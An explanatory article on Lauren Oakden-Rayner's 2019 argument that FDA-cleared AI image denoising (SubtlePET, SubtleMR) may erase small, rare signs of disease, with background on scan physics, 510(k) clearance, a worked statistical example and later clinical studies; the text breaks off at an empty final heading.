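# Lauren Oakden-Rayner on the safety of FDA-cleared AI image denoising and enhancement

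## The two products the FDA cleared in 2018 and 2019

AI image enhancement in radiology uses trained neural networks to improve the quality of medical scans. The most common form is denoising, which means processing an image to remove random grain while keeping the underlying structure. A related technique, super-resolution, produces a sharper or more detailed image from a poorer one. In November 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared a denoiser for positron emission tomography (PET) from Subtle Medical, a company in Menlo Park, California. Ten months later the FDA cleared a second Subtle Medical product, for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

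Lauren Oakden-Rayner is a radiologist in South Australia and a research fellow at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, and specialises in medical AI safety, according to the University of Adelaide's directory. In the October 2019 post *The FDA has approved AI-based PET/MRI "denoising". How safe is this technology?* (which carries the earlier byline Luke Oakden-Rayner), Oakden-Rayner asked whether anyone had shown "super-resolution" to be safe, using the term for the whole class of technology, including denoisers.

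### Why faster scans are noisier

Before a PET scan, a technologist injects the patient with a tracer, a molecule that carries a radioactive atom. The scanner then counts the decays, which happen at random. If a small region of the body produces N recorded decays on average, the count varies from one scan to the next by about √N. Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal in a region divided by the random variation there, so here it is N/√N, or √N. A region that yields 10,000 counts has an SNR of 100. If the scan is a quarter as long, the region yields 2,500 counts and the SNR falls by half, to 50. Injecting a quarter of the dose has the same effect, and the term low-count PET covers both cases. The square-root rule is the usual starting point, but real PET images are more complicated because the calculation that builds the picture mixes counts from different parts of the body.

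The same rule applies to MRI, although MRI involves no radioactivity. The scanner sends in radio pulses that disturb the protons in the body, then records the faint signal they give off as they relax. The patient's body and the receiver's electronics add random noise to every recording. When the scanner repeats a measurement n times and sums the results, the signal grows n-fold but the noise grows only √n-fold, so with other settings fixed, the SNR rises with the square root of scan time. Engineers cannot simply fire the pulses faster, because the protons need time to relax in between. Oakden-Rayner illustrated the problem with a head image that simulated a tenth of the normal scan time. By the square-root rule, its SNR would be a little under a third of normal. Radiologists call an image that noisy "non-diagnostic" and would ordinarily repeat the scan instead of reporting on it.

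Hospitals still want accelerated scans, which take less time than usual, mainly for financial reasons. By Oakden-Rayner's figures, an MRI machine handles one patient every 20 to 30 minutes, or one to two dozen a day, and those patients have to cover the cost of buying and running it. A five-minute scan of the same quality might allow two to five times as many patients, with the time needed to prepare them becoming the bottleneck. Shorter scans are also easier for children and anyone else who struggles to hold still. In PET, a hospital can instead keep the usual scan time and lower the radiation dose.

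### How a network learns to denoise

Older denoising filters apply a rule an engineer wrote, such as replacing each pixel with an average of similar pixels nearby. A neural network instead learns its rule from examples, which developers collect as pairs of images of the same anatomy, one poor and one good. Such pairs are fairly easy to make in PET, because developers can discard three quarters of the counts recorded in a full-length scan to get roughly the image that a scan a quarter as long would have produced.

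In each round of training, the network turns the poor image x into an output f(x). A program measures how much f(x) differs from the good image y, often as the squared difference averaged over all the pixels, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the developers freeze the parameters, and from then on the network works as a fixed filter.

The output that minimises squared difference is E[y | x], the average of all the good images that could correspond to the poor one, weighted by how often each was paired with such an input in the training data. If a certain noisy patch was paired with a bright pixel (value 100) in nine training cases out of ten and with a dark pixel (value 0) in the tenth, the best output by this measure is 90. The training statistics hardly matter when noise is light, because x nearly determines y, but they matter a lot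 when noise is heavy. Other error measures produce different compromises, but all of them rely on the training data where the scan is uninformative.

An MRI machine records samples of a radio signal, and a PET machine records pairs of photons along lines through the body. A calculation called reconstruction turns this raw data into an image. Software of this kind can work either during reconstruction or on the finished image, and researchers describe both options in *AI-Based Applications Boost Image Quality*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. AUTOMAP, a method from Massachusetts General Hospital, does the reconstruction itself. Its developers trained it on everyday pictures (cats, dogs, trees, houses), each paired with the raw data that a scanner would have recorded from it. Physics World called learned reconstruction "a radical shift" from the classical techniques,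 which rest on mathematical theory and use no earlier images.

Post-processing, which both Subtle Medical products use, starts from the finished image instead. This is more convenient, since the software can work with any maker's scanner and needs only the files that the hospital already stores. But a post-processor can't recover information lost during reconstruction. Reconstruction software can be designed to check a candidate image against the scanner's measurements, which a post-processor doesn't have.

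### Clearance is not approval

Oakden-Rayner's title and the RSNA article both use the word "approving" for the FDA's decision on the technology, which is strictly incorrect. The FDA sorts devices by risk and reserves "approval" for the highest-risk class, such as mechanical heart valves, whose makers must provide scientific evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Moderate-risk devices generally need 510(k) clearance, which allows a device to be marketed because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate device. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, about 98% of the devices that need any review before sale go through the 510(k) process.

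As the FDA explains in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the 510(k) standard is comparative, while approval requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. Shapiro explains that a new device may use quite different technology from its predicate if it is no less safe or effective than the older device and the change raises no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. Clinical data are included only "as appropriate", so it is not unusual for a 510(k) file to contain no clinical trial. The average file is more than 1,000 pages long, but the public normally sees only a few pages of summary written by the manufacturer.

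Under a federal regulation (FindLaw, *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*), clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that gives the impression of official approval is guilty of misbranding. The FDA pointed Subtle Medical to this regulation in both of its clearance letters.

### SubtlePET

The FDA received the application for the first product, SubtlePET (file number K182336), on 28 August 2018 and found the product "Substantially Equivalent" on 30 November 2018, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The clearance covers "transfer, storage, and noise reduction" of PET images made with fluorodeoxyglucose, a radioactive sugar that many tumours absorb in large amounts, or with amyloid tracers, which bind to protein deposits in the brain.

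In the summary, Subtle Medical describes a convolutional neural network, which computes each pixel of the output from the pixels around it. The network uses residual learning, meaning that it predicts the noise as a separate component so that the software can subtract it from the image. The software takes images from the scanner or the hospital's archive and sends the processed versions to the workstations where radiologists already read scans. The text of the summary is on the website of Innolitics, a firm with an online library of FDA device files.

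The predicate was Sapheneia Clarity, a Swedish program that the FDA had cleared on 26 April 2007. It also works on the neighbourhood of each pixel, but it uses a statistical rule that an engineer designed. The rule estimates the dominant structure, strengthens it, and suppresses the rest as noise. Sapheneia's summary, also on the Innolitics site, contains no results from tests on images. The company promised to complete integration and beta testing before release. Subtle Medical argued that both products were fixed nonlinear filters that use information from neighbouring pixels, and that they differed mainly in the type of scan.

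For SubtlePET, Subtle Medical reported only four "non-clinical performance tests". Three were software tests of whether every design requirement had a matching check, whether the labelling and functions met their specifications, and whether the whole chain from incoming to outgoing image worked in simulated use. The fourth was a bench test of noise reduction, in which the company ran the program on "representative cases of human data" from earlier studies and found "a significant average increase in quantitative metrics for all cases". The summary does not give the names of those metrics, the number of cases, the length of the scans or an acceptance criterion (a result, fixed in advance, that the product had to reach).

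### SubtleMR

The FDA cleared SubtleMR (K191688) on 16 September 2019, and Subtle Medical (2019) announced the clearance on 15 October, which prompted Oakden-Rayner's post. One mode of the product reduces noise in MRI scans of the head, spine, neck and knee. The other increases sharpness, but only in head scans made without a contrast agent, an injected dye that makes some tissues stand out. According to the summary, again on the Innolitics site, the inputs are "standard of care MRI images", meaning images acquired with the normal clinical scan time, and the enhanced version is stored beside the original in the archive.

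The predicate here was ZOOM, from Zetta Medical Technologies of Illinois, which the FDA had cleared on 24 April 2018. ZOOM is a wavelet filter. It splits an image into bands of coarser and finer detail, shrinks the values in each band towards zero, and rebuilds the image from the result. The shrinking step, soft thresholding, replaces each value w with sign(w) · max(|w| − λ, 0), so anything smaller in magnitude than the threshold λ becomes zero and anything larger moves λ closer to zero. The idea is that noise is spread over many small values, while real edges produce a few large ones. Zetta tested ZOOM on 64 datasets from a phantom, a manufactured test object with known contents, using scanners from four makers. According to the text on Innolitics, the software had to raise SNR by at least 10% without harming the resolution of high-contrast or low-contrast detail, and it passed.

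The FDA had cleared both predicates by comparison with the same older product, the SharpView image enhancement system made by the Swedish company ContextVision. According to the Innolitics copy of its file, that version of SharpView was cleared in January 2003 by comparison with an earlier one. The clearances of the two neural networks therefore trace back, through a series of comparisons, to one conventional image filter.

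Subtle Medical tested SubtleMR on existing scans of patients, where Zetta had used a phantom, and it did publish acceptance criteria. For noise reduction there were two:

- The SNR of a selected region in each dataset had to be "on average improved by greater than or equal to 5%" over the original image.
- The visibility of small structures before and after processing "is on average less than or equal to 0.5 Likert scale points".

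The second sentence seems to be missing a word. Presumably the company meant that the *difference* in visibility before and after should average no more than half a point. A Likert scale is an ordered set of grades for recording a judgement as a number, for example from 1 for "not visible" to 5 for "clearly visible". If every second score moved by one grade, the average change would be half a point. In the summary, Subtle Medical did not say how many grades its scale had or who did the scoring.

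A scanner would need to measure for about 10% longer to get the same 5% gain in SNR, because SNR increases with the square root of measurement time (1.05² ≈ 1.10).

To pass, the sharpening mode had to improve the thickness of anatomic structure and the sharpness of structure boundaries in at least 90% of the test datasets. SubtleMR passed both tests. The company published the passing thresholds but not the scores or the number of datasets. Oakden-Rayner's post focuses on what such tests can and cannot establish.

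### Four times faster

Neither clearance mentions shorter scans, either as a use or as something ruled out. In the SubtlePET summary, Subtle Medical compared its product with the predicate, Sapheneia Clarity. Under "Protocols", it listed "Standard scanner protocols" for SubtlePET and "Custom low dose protocols" for Sapheneia Clarity. Under image acquisition, it wrote that "the acquisition remains the same".

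Subtle Medical marketed SubtlePET on speed from the beginning. While the FDA was still reviewing the product, the company was advertising PET scans in a quarter of the time, or at up to 75% less radiation dose, according to AuntMinnie's *Subtle Medical to showcase AI software at RSNA 2018* (2018). Either change would cut the counts to a quarter and halve the SNR, so the software would have to double it to bring it back to normal. Five days after the clearance, in Imaging Technology News' *Subtle Medical Receives FDA Clearance, CE Mark for SubtlePET* (2018), a doctor at Hoag Hospital in California said that the product let staff "scan a patient four times faster than normal" with equal image quality, and spoke of an immediate return on investment. Enhao Gong, who founded the company with the Stanford radiologist Greg Zaharchuk, told RSNA that pilot sites had found the quality comparable to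 that of scans "that take four times as long". By October 2019 Subtle Medical was describing the clearance itself as one for enhancing images from "up to 4x faster PET scans". AuntMinnie reported that a later version, SubtleHD(PET), came with much the same promise.

The company was more restrained about SubtleMR, at least after the FDA cleared it. In 2018 it had said the product would significantly accelerate MRI scans. Its October 2019 announcement instead discussed better quality in noisy images and patients who find it hard to hold still. Only a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, quoted in the announcement, mentioned exam time, saying that deep learning "redefines the usual negotiation between exam time and image quality". Within about a week, MedImaging International's *AI Processing Software Improves MRI Image Quality* (2019) described SubtleMR as "reducing acquisition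 time" and raising the number of exams, though the FDA had cleared it on the basis of standard-of-care images.

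## The 2019 argument that image enhancement can erase disease

Oakden-Rayner's post is mostly about the technology in general and covers SubtleMR only near the end. Its main example is a head MRI in three versions: a normal diagnostic scan, a simulation of that scan done in a tenth of the time, and a network's attempt to recover the diagnostic scan from the noisy simulation. None of these images is SubtleMR output. In a summary Oakden-Rayner admits is cynical, such software has to "guess what it would have looked like if you scanned it for longer". The network's image looks good overall, a little blurred but with nothing badly out of place. The argument is based on two small patches of that image.

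### The scalp and the neck

At the forehead, the layers of the scalp appear as diagonal stripes. In the diagnostic scan, the upper stripe is duller than the one beneath it. In the noisy scan, the two look about equally bright, yet the network's version shows the difference correctly. Oakden-Rayner argues that the training data would have contained thousands of heads, all with a dull layer over a bright one, so the network fills in that pattern.

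The diagnostic scan has a black dot at the back of the neck, where a blood vessel is seen end-on. The network's version has fat in the same place. Small vessels vary in position more than almost any other anatomy, so nearly every training image has fat at that exact spot, and the noisy scan gives no strong sign of anything else. The post describes a vessel there as outside the training distribution, meaning the network has seen few or no examples of it. If this is right, such software will tend to produce images of people with no superficial blood vessels.

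That would be harmless in itself, because radiologists rarely need to see those vessels, but much disease is also small, rare or variable in position. For example, Oakden-Rayner (2021) notes in the doctoral thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* that breast screening detects cancer in only 0.3% to 0.7% of patients. A collection of several hundred thousand scans may contain a few dozen examples of a particular disease, mostly in its common forms.

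The post gives two examples from brain MRI. One is the swallow-tail sign, a forked pattern in the brainstem of healthy people that fades in Parkinson's disease. The fork is one or two centimetres across, and the gap in it is perhaps a millimetre. A network that favours normal anatomy could draw the gap in a patient who has lost it. The other example is amyloid angiopathy, in which protein builds up in the walls of small brain vessels and makes them prone to bleed. The bleeds appear as scattered black dots, much like the vessel that vanished from the neck image.

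Oakden-Rayner's worst case is software that deletes the signs of a disease and returns an image that looks fit for diagnosis. Radiologists know not to rely on a grainy scan, and this judgement of quality is "a safety net in current practice". Enhancement removes the grain even when it doesn't recover the missing information, so the radiologist loses that warning.

This is also why Oakden-Rayner objects to the word "denoising", calling it "a bit cheeky". The word suggests that the software removes noise from an otherwise normal image. Oakden-Rayner prefers the machine learning term "hallucination", which here means a plausible but false feature that the software adds, or a real feature that it removes. The objection is fair, although "denoising" does describe the arithmetic. SubtlePET, for instance, subtracts its network's estimate of the noise. If that estimate includes a faint tumour, the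 software removes the tumour too. Conventional filters such as ZOOM can also do this, and a trained network differs mainly in how realistic the result can look.

### A one-pixel example

The post contains no calculation, but a simple one with invented numbers shows how the mechanism works and when it matters. Suppose a dot fills exactly one pixel, and 1 in 1,000 otherwise identical places contains such a dot. In a full-length scan, the contrast between the dot and the surrounding fat is 6 times the noise (the standard deviation of the random variation). A scan a quarter as long has half the SNR, so the contrast is 3 times the noise.

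Write c for the contrast in units of noise, and suppose that the measurement at this pixel happens to equal the dot's true contrast. If the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve), the probability density of a measurement at distance d from the true value is proportional to exp(−d²/2). The distance is 0 if a dot is present and c if the pixel is plain fat. The measurement therefore favours a dot by a likelihood ratio of

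exp(c²/2).

The likelihood ratio is exp(18), or about 66 million, in the full scan and exp(4.5), or about 90, in the quarter-time scan. Before the measurement, the odds of a dot were 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives about 66,000 to 1 in favour of a dot in the full scan, but only about 90 to 999 in the quarter-time scan, a probability of about 8%.

A network trained on squared error outputs the average of the possibilities, which here is the probability of a dot multiplied by the dot's contrast. The ideal network would therefore show the dot at almost full contrast in the first case and at about 8% of its contrast in the quarter-time scan. At 8%, the dot is about a quarter as strong as the noise the software removed, and a reader would probably miss it.

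Nothing has malfunctioned. Noise alone would produce a reading of 3 or more at about 1.3 of every 1,000 places, so a person looking at the unprocessed scan could not have been sure the dot was real either. But they would have seen how noisy the scan was.

Making the output sharper would not bring the dot back. Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Noise2Noise*, a paper on training networks to restore images, that averaging causes the blur typical of these networks, and that researchers have tried to reduce it with other training measures. Training on absolute error gives the median instead of the mean, and when the probability of a dot is 8%, the median is plain fat. A network that always had to produce a realistic picture would show either a whole dot or none, and none would usually be correct. Oakden-Rayner allows that better algorithms may solve the blurring in the example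 image, but in a case like this one they would also remove the last trace of the dot.

The result depends heavily on scan time. Contrast in units of noise grows with the square root of scan time, so c²/2 is proportional to scan time, and the likelihood ratio falls exponentially as the scan gets shorter. The table shows the share of the dot's contrast that would remain, again for a measurement equal to the true contrast.

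| How often such a dot occurs | Full scan | Half the time | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 places | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 91% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 places | over 99.9% | 89% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 million places | 87% | 0.08% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Size matters in the same way. If the dot covered four pixels with independent noise, the quarter-time scan would provide four readings, and their likelihood ratios would multiply to exp(4 × 4.5) = exp(18), as much evidence as the full scan gave for one pixel. So the example supports the post's claim about features that are both small and rare, provided the input is poor enough.

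### How strong the argument is

Oakden-Rayner wrote that the example image shows "pretty convincingly" that this sort of AI will probably fail on the features of disease, particularly small and rare ones. One picture of a healthy head is too little evidence for that conclusion. One miss in one trial is statistically compatible with a true miss rate from 2.5% to 100%, and even that range assumes that nobody picked the vessel because it had disappeared. The image makes this type of failure plausible, but measuring how often it happens would require many scans of patients with known disease.

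The explanation of the missing vessel also has a problem. According to the post, fat appears at that spot in "99.99999…%" of people, which, taken literally, puts a vessel there in one person in 10 million. But a convolutional network such as SubtlePET's applies the same filters across the whole image. If it uses only a small neighbourhood for each pixel, it has little information about which part of the body it is processing, and it can't learn that vessels are rare at one exact point in the neck. It can learn how often dark dots appear in fat generally, and these are far more common because every head contains many small vessels. That moves the example from the bottom row of the table towards the middle one. However, the product summary in Innolitics' *SubtlePET (K182336)* doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood, and a deep network can use a large part of the image, so this objection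 weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

By the same reasoning, a network may not need to see a disease in training to preserve it, as long as it is locally similar to something in the training data. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, found some support for this in networks that reconstruct brain images from a quarter of the usual raw data. Networks trained only on scans without disease reproduced both small and large abnormalities about as accurately as networks trained on scans with and without disease. However, the study measured similarity to the image made from the full data and did not ask radiologists to make diagnoses.

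The quality of the input probably matters most. The *Noise2Noise* team said in NVIDIA's *AI Can Now Fix Your Grainy Photos* (2018) that a network cannot learn to pick up "features that are not there in the input data". The post's example simulates a tenth of the normal scan time, whereas Subtle Medical advertised a quarter for SubtlePET, and the FDA cleared SubtleMR for standard-of-care images. In the middle row of the table, those three cases correspond to about 0.6%, 8% and nearly 100% of the dot's contrast. A real scan is more complex than a single pixel, so these percentages are not predictions about either product, but the ordering should hold. The argument is therefore serious for accelerated scans but fairly weak for ordinary scans that a hospital wants to look cleaner.

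### The complaint about the FDA's tests

As far as Oakden-Rayner could tell, the FDA required Subtle Medical to show only that SubtleMR produces "decent looking images". The acceptance criteria covered signal-to-noise ratio, the visibility of small structures and the sharpness of edges, but not diagnostic accuracy, which is how often readers correctly identify disease or its absence, judged against a reliable reference. She argues that regulators should ask "are the images diagnostic?" rather than whether they look similar.

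The one-pixel example shows how much the answers to those questions can differ. A filter that ignored the quarter-time scan and output plain fat everywhere would delete every dot, but it would greatly improve both the mean squared error and the SNR. In units of the noise variance, the mean squared error of the unprocessed scan is 1. The filter's output is wrong by 3 standard deviations of the noise at one place in 1,000, so its mean squared error is 9/1,000, an improvement of more than 99%. The random variation in any region falls to zero, which makes the SNR arbitrarily high.

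Subtle Medical's visibility criterion offers limited protection against a filter like that. Oakden-Rayner accepts that the company showed that small structures looked fairly similar before and after processing. However, the criterion was an average, so a few structures could vanish as long as most stayed visible. The SubtleMR summary on the Innolitics site also doesn't include whether any of the structures were signs of disease.

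The post concedes that public 510(k) summaries are often incomplete, so the FDA may have seen evidence that outsiders have not. It discusses Subtle Medical because no other company had such clearances, and Oakden-Rayner did not blame the company for being first with a new and untested technology. The most important concession is that SubtleMR's cleared input is a standard-of-care image, which the radiologist could have read without the software. The original stays in the archive, so a suspicious radiologist can always compare it with the enhanced version.

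Oakden-Rayner thought it "a bit silly" to assume that radiologists will check the original images. The post offers no evidence on that point, but the doubt is reasonable, since checking every original would mean reading the scan twice. The post also predicted that enhancement would not stay limited to images that are already good. It called making good images look better "a questionable value proposition at best" and said the commercial aim is to turn fast, non-diagnostic scans into diagnostic ones. Once a hospital does that, keeping the original is much less of a safeguard, because the original is the noisy scan. The radiologist can see from it that the input was poor, but has no full-length scan that shows what the software removed.

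### Testing for the disease that goes missing

Oakden-Rayner called for urgent, independent clinical testing of the core technology, probably by an academic centre or a group of them. Ideally, a clinical trial would show that patients do as well with enhanced images as with normal ones. At a minimum, she wanted evidence that doctors can diagnose disease from the enhanced images. Though sceptical, she wrote that the technology could work, and that the possible savings and wider access to scans made it worth exploring.

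Oakden-Rayner acknowledges in the post that trials before sale were unlikely. Randomised trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky, according to the Oakden-Rayner thesis, and the FDA lets companies sell low-risk and medium-risk AI without them. The thesis also includes an example of why skipping trials is worrying. In the 1990s and 2000s, clinics across the United States adopted an earlier generation of software for spotting breast cancer because of good laboratory results. The benefit did not appear in practice, and the software may have done harm.

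Even the minimum is demanding, because thousands of diseases can appear on a brain MRI. The post says that patients are at risk if just one of them fails to show up 5% of the time. A failure of that size could easily go unnoticed in an overall accuracy figure. If a test includes 1,000 abnormal scans, 20 of them from patients with the disease, missing 5% of the 20 lowers the overall detection rate by one scan, or a tenth of a percentage point. In routine use, the same fault would affect one in 20 patients with that disease, and their scans would look clean.

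In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon discuss the same problem in diagnostic AI. In their hypothetical case, doctors and an AI system each detect 95% of cancers, but the cancers the system misses are mostly of a rare, aggressive type for which delay is fatal. They also report on a real chest X-ray model that did much worse on collapsed lungs without a chest drain than on those with one. The patients without a drain were still waiting for treatment.

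A test of one disease would need 59 cases without a miss to rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. If the software loses the disease in 5% of patients, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. A single miss raises the requirement to 93 cases. Each patient would also need a standard-of-care image on which the disease is visible, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the software had removed the disease or the original scan had failed to show it.

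Fifty-nine cases is not many for a common disease, but testing for 1,000 diseases would take 59,000 confirmed cases, which no company is going to collect. Oakden-Rayner therefore suggested that experts might define a shorter list of high-risk features. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon set out a way to do this, in which professional bodies would list the important variants of each disease, pick those that are both dangerous and likely to cause errors, and ask developers to test on those. Developers would search for known cases instead of gathering more scans at random, because finding 59 examples of a disease present in one scan in 10,000 would take about 590,000 random scans.

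They would back this up by having experts audit the software's errors after release. That is harder for image enhancement than for diagnostic software, because an auditor can check a diagnosis against the scan but can't tell from an enhanced image that a lesion has been erased. The auditor would need a longer scan of the same patient or a later diagnosis to discover the error.

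## How researchers and radiologists received and tested the concern

The Health Care Blog, an American site about health policy and technology, republished Oakden-Rayner's post. There is little other sign of a direct response. Subtle Medical is not known to have replied publicly, and the main clinical studies of its two products do not cite the post. Later research on the problem is therefore not evidence of the post's influence, and Oakden-Rayner wrote that "many other people" shared the safety concerns.

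The subject had already come up in a radiology journal. *Deep-Learning Super-Resolution MRI: Getting Something From Nothing* (Chong, 2020) is an editorial from McGill University's radiology department. The *Journal of Magnetic Resonance Imaging* published it online on 6 October 2019, nine days before Subtle Medical announced the clearance of SubtleMR.

Other radiologists were enthusiastic. Christopher Hess, who chaired the radiology department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), expected "significant downstream value for imaging operations and for patient experience" (Fischer, 2019, *FDA approves sale of Subtle Medical's SubtleMR software*). Members of that department later ran one of the clinical tests of SubtleMR.

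### Laboratory tests

In 2020 an international team of mathematicians published tests of six neural networks, including AUTOMAP, that reconstruct medical images from raw scanner data. The team tried tiny disturbances chosen to do the most damage, small structural changes such as a tumour in a brain image, and changes in how much data the scanner sampled, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Diagnostic errors may stem from AI-based reconstructions*. Physics World's *AI-reconstructed medical images can’t be trusted* (2020) reported that the networks altered images in ways that could affect diagnosis, and that several systems had this fault.

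The tiny disturbances are the least relevant to hospital practice. The team designed them to find each network's weak point, and the random noise in a real scan is very unlikely to produce the same pattern. The tumour test is much closer to Oakden-Rayner's worry, because real patients have small structures that most other patients lack.

A manufacturer's test gave a more reassuring result. In *Performance characterization of a novel deep learning-based MR image reconstruction pipeline* (2020), Lebel, a GE Healthcare employee, examined AIR Recon DL, a network the company builds into its MRI scanners. Two readers looked at simulated discs, 1 to 12 pixels wide, in random noise and recorded whether they could see each disc before and after processing. The network made the larger discs easier to see and left the single-pixel discs about as visible as before. The readers needed a contrast of about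 5 times the noise to see a single-pixel disc reliably, with or without processing.

In the earlier one-pixel example, the dot's contrast on the quarter-time scan is only 3 times the noise. By Lebel's result, a reader would often miss that dot on the unprocessed scan too. So the network may remove little that a person could have used, apart from the visible grain, which is a cue to be careful. However, Lebel's readers knew where every disc was, so the test could not detect false ones, and a plain disc in pure noise is far simpler than a lesion in a brain.

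Lebel also used a mathematical observer, a program that multiplies an image by a fixed template and adds up the result to decide whether a square is present. The program did better on the processed images for all three sizes of square. It had to estimate its template from examples, and presumably the estimate worked better on cleaner images. The network can't have recovered lost information, because when the square, its position and the background are known and the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, no processing can improve on the best template applied to the original image.

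When GE designed the network, it avoided using a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce output that looks real, because of "potential hallucinations of new features".

All of these networks work on raw data, whereas SubtleMR and SubtlePET work on finished images, a difference that might matter. In *Problems in Assessing AI Image Quality*, a set of slides on CT from the German Cancer Research Center, Kachelrieß wrote that removed or invented lesions "may easily happen" when AI processes images but are very unlikely when it processes the scanner's raw projections. Kachelrieß listed the overall likelihood as unknown and the clinical risk as high. This is one expert's judgement about CT, and the mathematicians' results suggest that access to raw data doesn't guarantee safety.

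### SubtleMR on faster brain scans

Rudie, Gleason and Barkovich (2022) report the UCSF test of SubtleMR in *Clinical Assessment of Deep Learning–based Super-Resolution for 3D Volumetric Brain MRI*. The study included 32 consecutive patients, 25 of whom were having check-ups after treatment for a brain tumour. Each patient had the standard scans and then faster versions with half as many measurements in one direction, which cut the time by about 45% and saved 5 minutes and 12 seconds over a full set of three scans. SubtleMR then sharpened the fast scans.

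The post had predicted this kind of use. The UCSF team ran the software on accelerated scans instead of standard-of-care ones. They also used it to sharpen contrast scans from 29 of the patients, although the 2019 summary had not covered contrast scans.

Four neuroradiologists, who did not know which images had been enhanced, scored them from 1 to 5 for perceived SNR, visibility of anatomy, overall quality, artefacts and their own diagnostic confidence. On the two types of scan without contrast, the enhanced images scored as well as the standard ones or slightly better. They scored worse on the contrast scans, where the average fell from 4.2 to 3.9 for visibility of anatomy, from 4.0 to 3.7 for overall quality and from 4.2 to 4.0 for diagnostic confidence.

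Rudie and colleagues concluded that the enhanced scans were non-inferior (no more than 0.25 points worse) on every measure. This looks too strong for the contrast scans, since two of those drops are about 0.3 points. The statistics are also odd. A non-inferiority test normally starts by assuming the new method is worse and checks whether the data rule that out. The researchers instead reported that the data did not rule out non-inferiority, which is much easier to achieve, especially with 32 patients. The readers also didn't agree well with each other, and their kappa scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

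Nobody in the study counted lesions on the two sets of images or checked the readers against a confirmed diagnosis, so it measured appearance and confidence but not diagnostic accuracy. The paper still says that the faster scans do not sacrifice "diagnostic quality".

The only objective measurement was the apparent width of the septum pellucidum, a very thin membrane in the middle of the brain. One of two raters measured an average of 1.65 mm on the standard scans, 2.58 mm on the fast scans and 1.79 mm on the enhanced ones, so the enhancement did improve sharpness. But nearly everyone has this membrane in nearly the same place, so it is more like the scalp in Oakden-Rayner's example than the missing blood vessel. A network could learn to reproduce it well and still lose a small metastasis. Rudie and colleagues acknowledge the concern about lost information and recommend testing on metastases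 under 3 mm, though they also cite research in which reconstruction networks recovered fine detail accurately.

Four of the ten authors worked at Subtle Medical, and a fifth, Greg Zaharchuk, co-founded it. The company supplied the software free, and its staff helped with the statistics. According to the paper, they did not control the choice of patients or the approach to the analysis.

*Deep Learning Enables 60% Accelerated Volumetric Brain MRI While Preserving Quantitative Performance*, by Bash, Wang and colleagues, also had Subtle Medical employees as five of its nine authors. In that trial, readers preferred the enhanced images to the longer standard scans, and measurements of brain volume predicted disease status equally well from both. Volume is useful for following dementia but is a poor test for small lesions, because a brain region covers so many pixels that losing a few hardly changes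 the measurement.

Small lesions sometimes disappear from accelerated MRI. On scans enhanced with a commercial tool, readers missed five of 94 brain metastases in 33 patients, and the smallest and faintest were the most likely to be missed. That is about the 5% failure rate that Oakden-Rayner had said would endanger patients. The scans used an unusual fast protocol, though, and missing one metastasis matters less when the patient has several others. At the two- to fourfold accelerations common in practice, invented or deleted lesions are probably rare, but few studies have looked for them properly.

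### SubtlePET at a lower dose

Research on SubtlePET has come closer to testing the concern because it includes lesion counts. Katsari, Penna and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for reduced dose 18F-FDG PET examinations*, gave 61 cancer patients in Turin two thirds of the usual tracer dose and scanned each twice in a row. The first scan took the normal time and was processed with SubtlePET. The second took longer, to make up for the smaller dose, and served as the reference.

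In the reference reading, 46 patients had a total of 183 lesions and the other 15 had none. Four readers then assessed both sets of images separately. They found an average of 182.75 lesions on the processed scans and 181.75 on the reference scans, and no reader's two totals differed by more than three.

This is good evidence against large losses, but equal totals do not prove that readers saw the same lesions, because the software could have removed three real lesions and created three false ones. Katsari and colleagues report that no reader found a false-positive lesion on the processed scans. Yet two readers counted 185 and 186 lesions on those scans, compared with 183 in the reference reading, and the paper doesn't explain the extra ones. In patients with more than ten lesions, the count included only the ten with the highest tracer uptake, so it left out the faintest lesions, which a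 denoiser is most likely to remove.

Lesions were also less bright on the processed scans. The peak uptake of each patient's main lesion averaged 9.8 on the processed scans and 11.4 on the reference scans, a gap of 14%, and the processed value was lower on all three scanners. The paper treats this as no difference because it was not statistically significant, but the analysis used a test meant for two separate groups of patients, which is bad at detecting a consistent shift between two scans of the same person. Some of the gap may come from timing, since the reference scan came later and many tumours keep absorbing tracer. The team corrected for the delay, but only with a factor measured in the liver.

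Denoising can also prevent mistakes. In one patient with liver metastases, the unprocessed low-dose scan showed several bright spots that a doctor might have mistaken for new tumours. The spots were noise, and neither the processed scan nor the reference showed them. A fair test of the software also has to count the errors it prevents, because the alternative to an enhanced low-count scan is sometimes an unprocessed, noisy one.

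The study's main limitation is that it was a mild test, because using two thirds of the dose lowers the SNR by only 18%. In the one-pixel example, a dot that occurs in 1 of 1,000 places would keep about 99% of its contrast at that dose, compared with 8% at the quarter dose that Subtle Medical advertised. The study shows good overall agreement with a longer scan under easy conditions. It didn't measure diagnostic accuracy, since nobody confirmed the lesions independently of the scans. Affidea, the healthcare company that runs the centre, used the study to work out a business case and agreed to pay 15% to 20% of its savings on tracer for the software.

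Two other groups tested AI enhancement on PET scans with half the usual counts. At Stanford, doctors using Subtle Medical's algorithm correctly assessed treatment response in 20 lymphoma patients at a simulated half dose, according to Health Imaging's *AI drops tracer dose required for PET/MRI by 50%*. The Baclesse cancer centre in Caen found that SubtlePET restored the image quality of scans done in half the usual time, according to *AI software can cut PET scan time in half*.

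### Counting missed and invented findings

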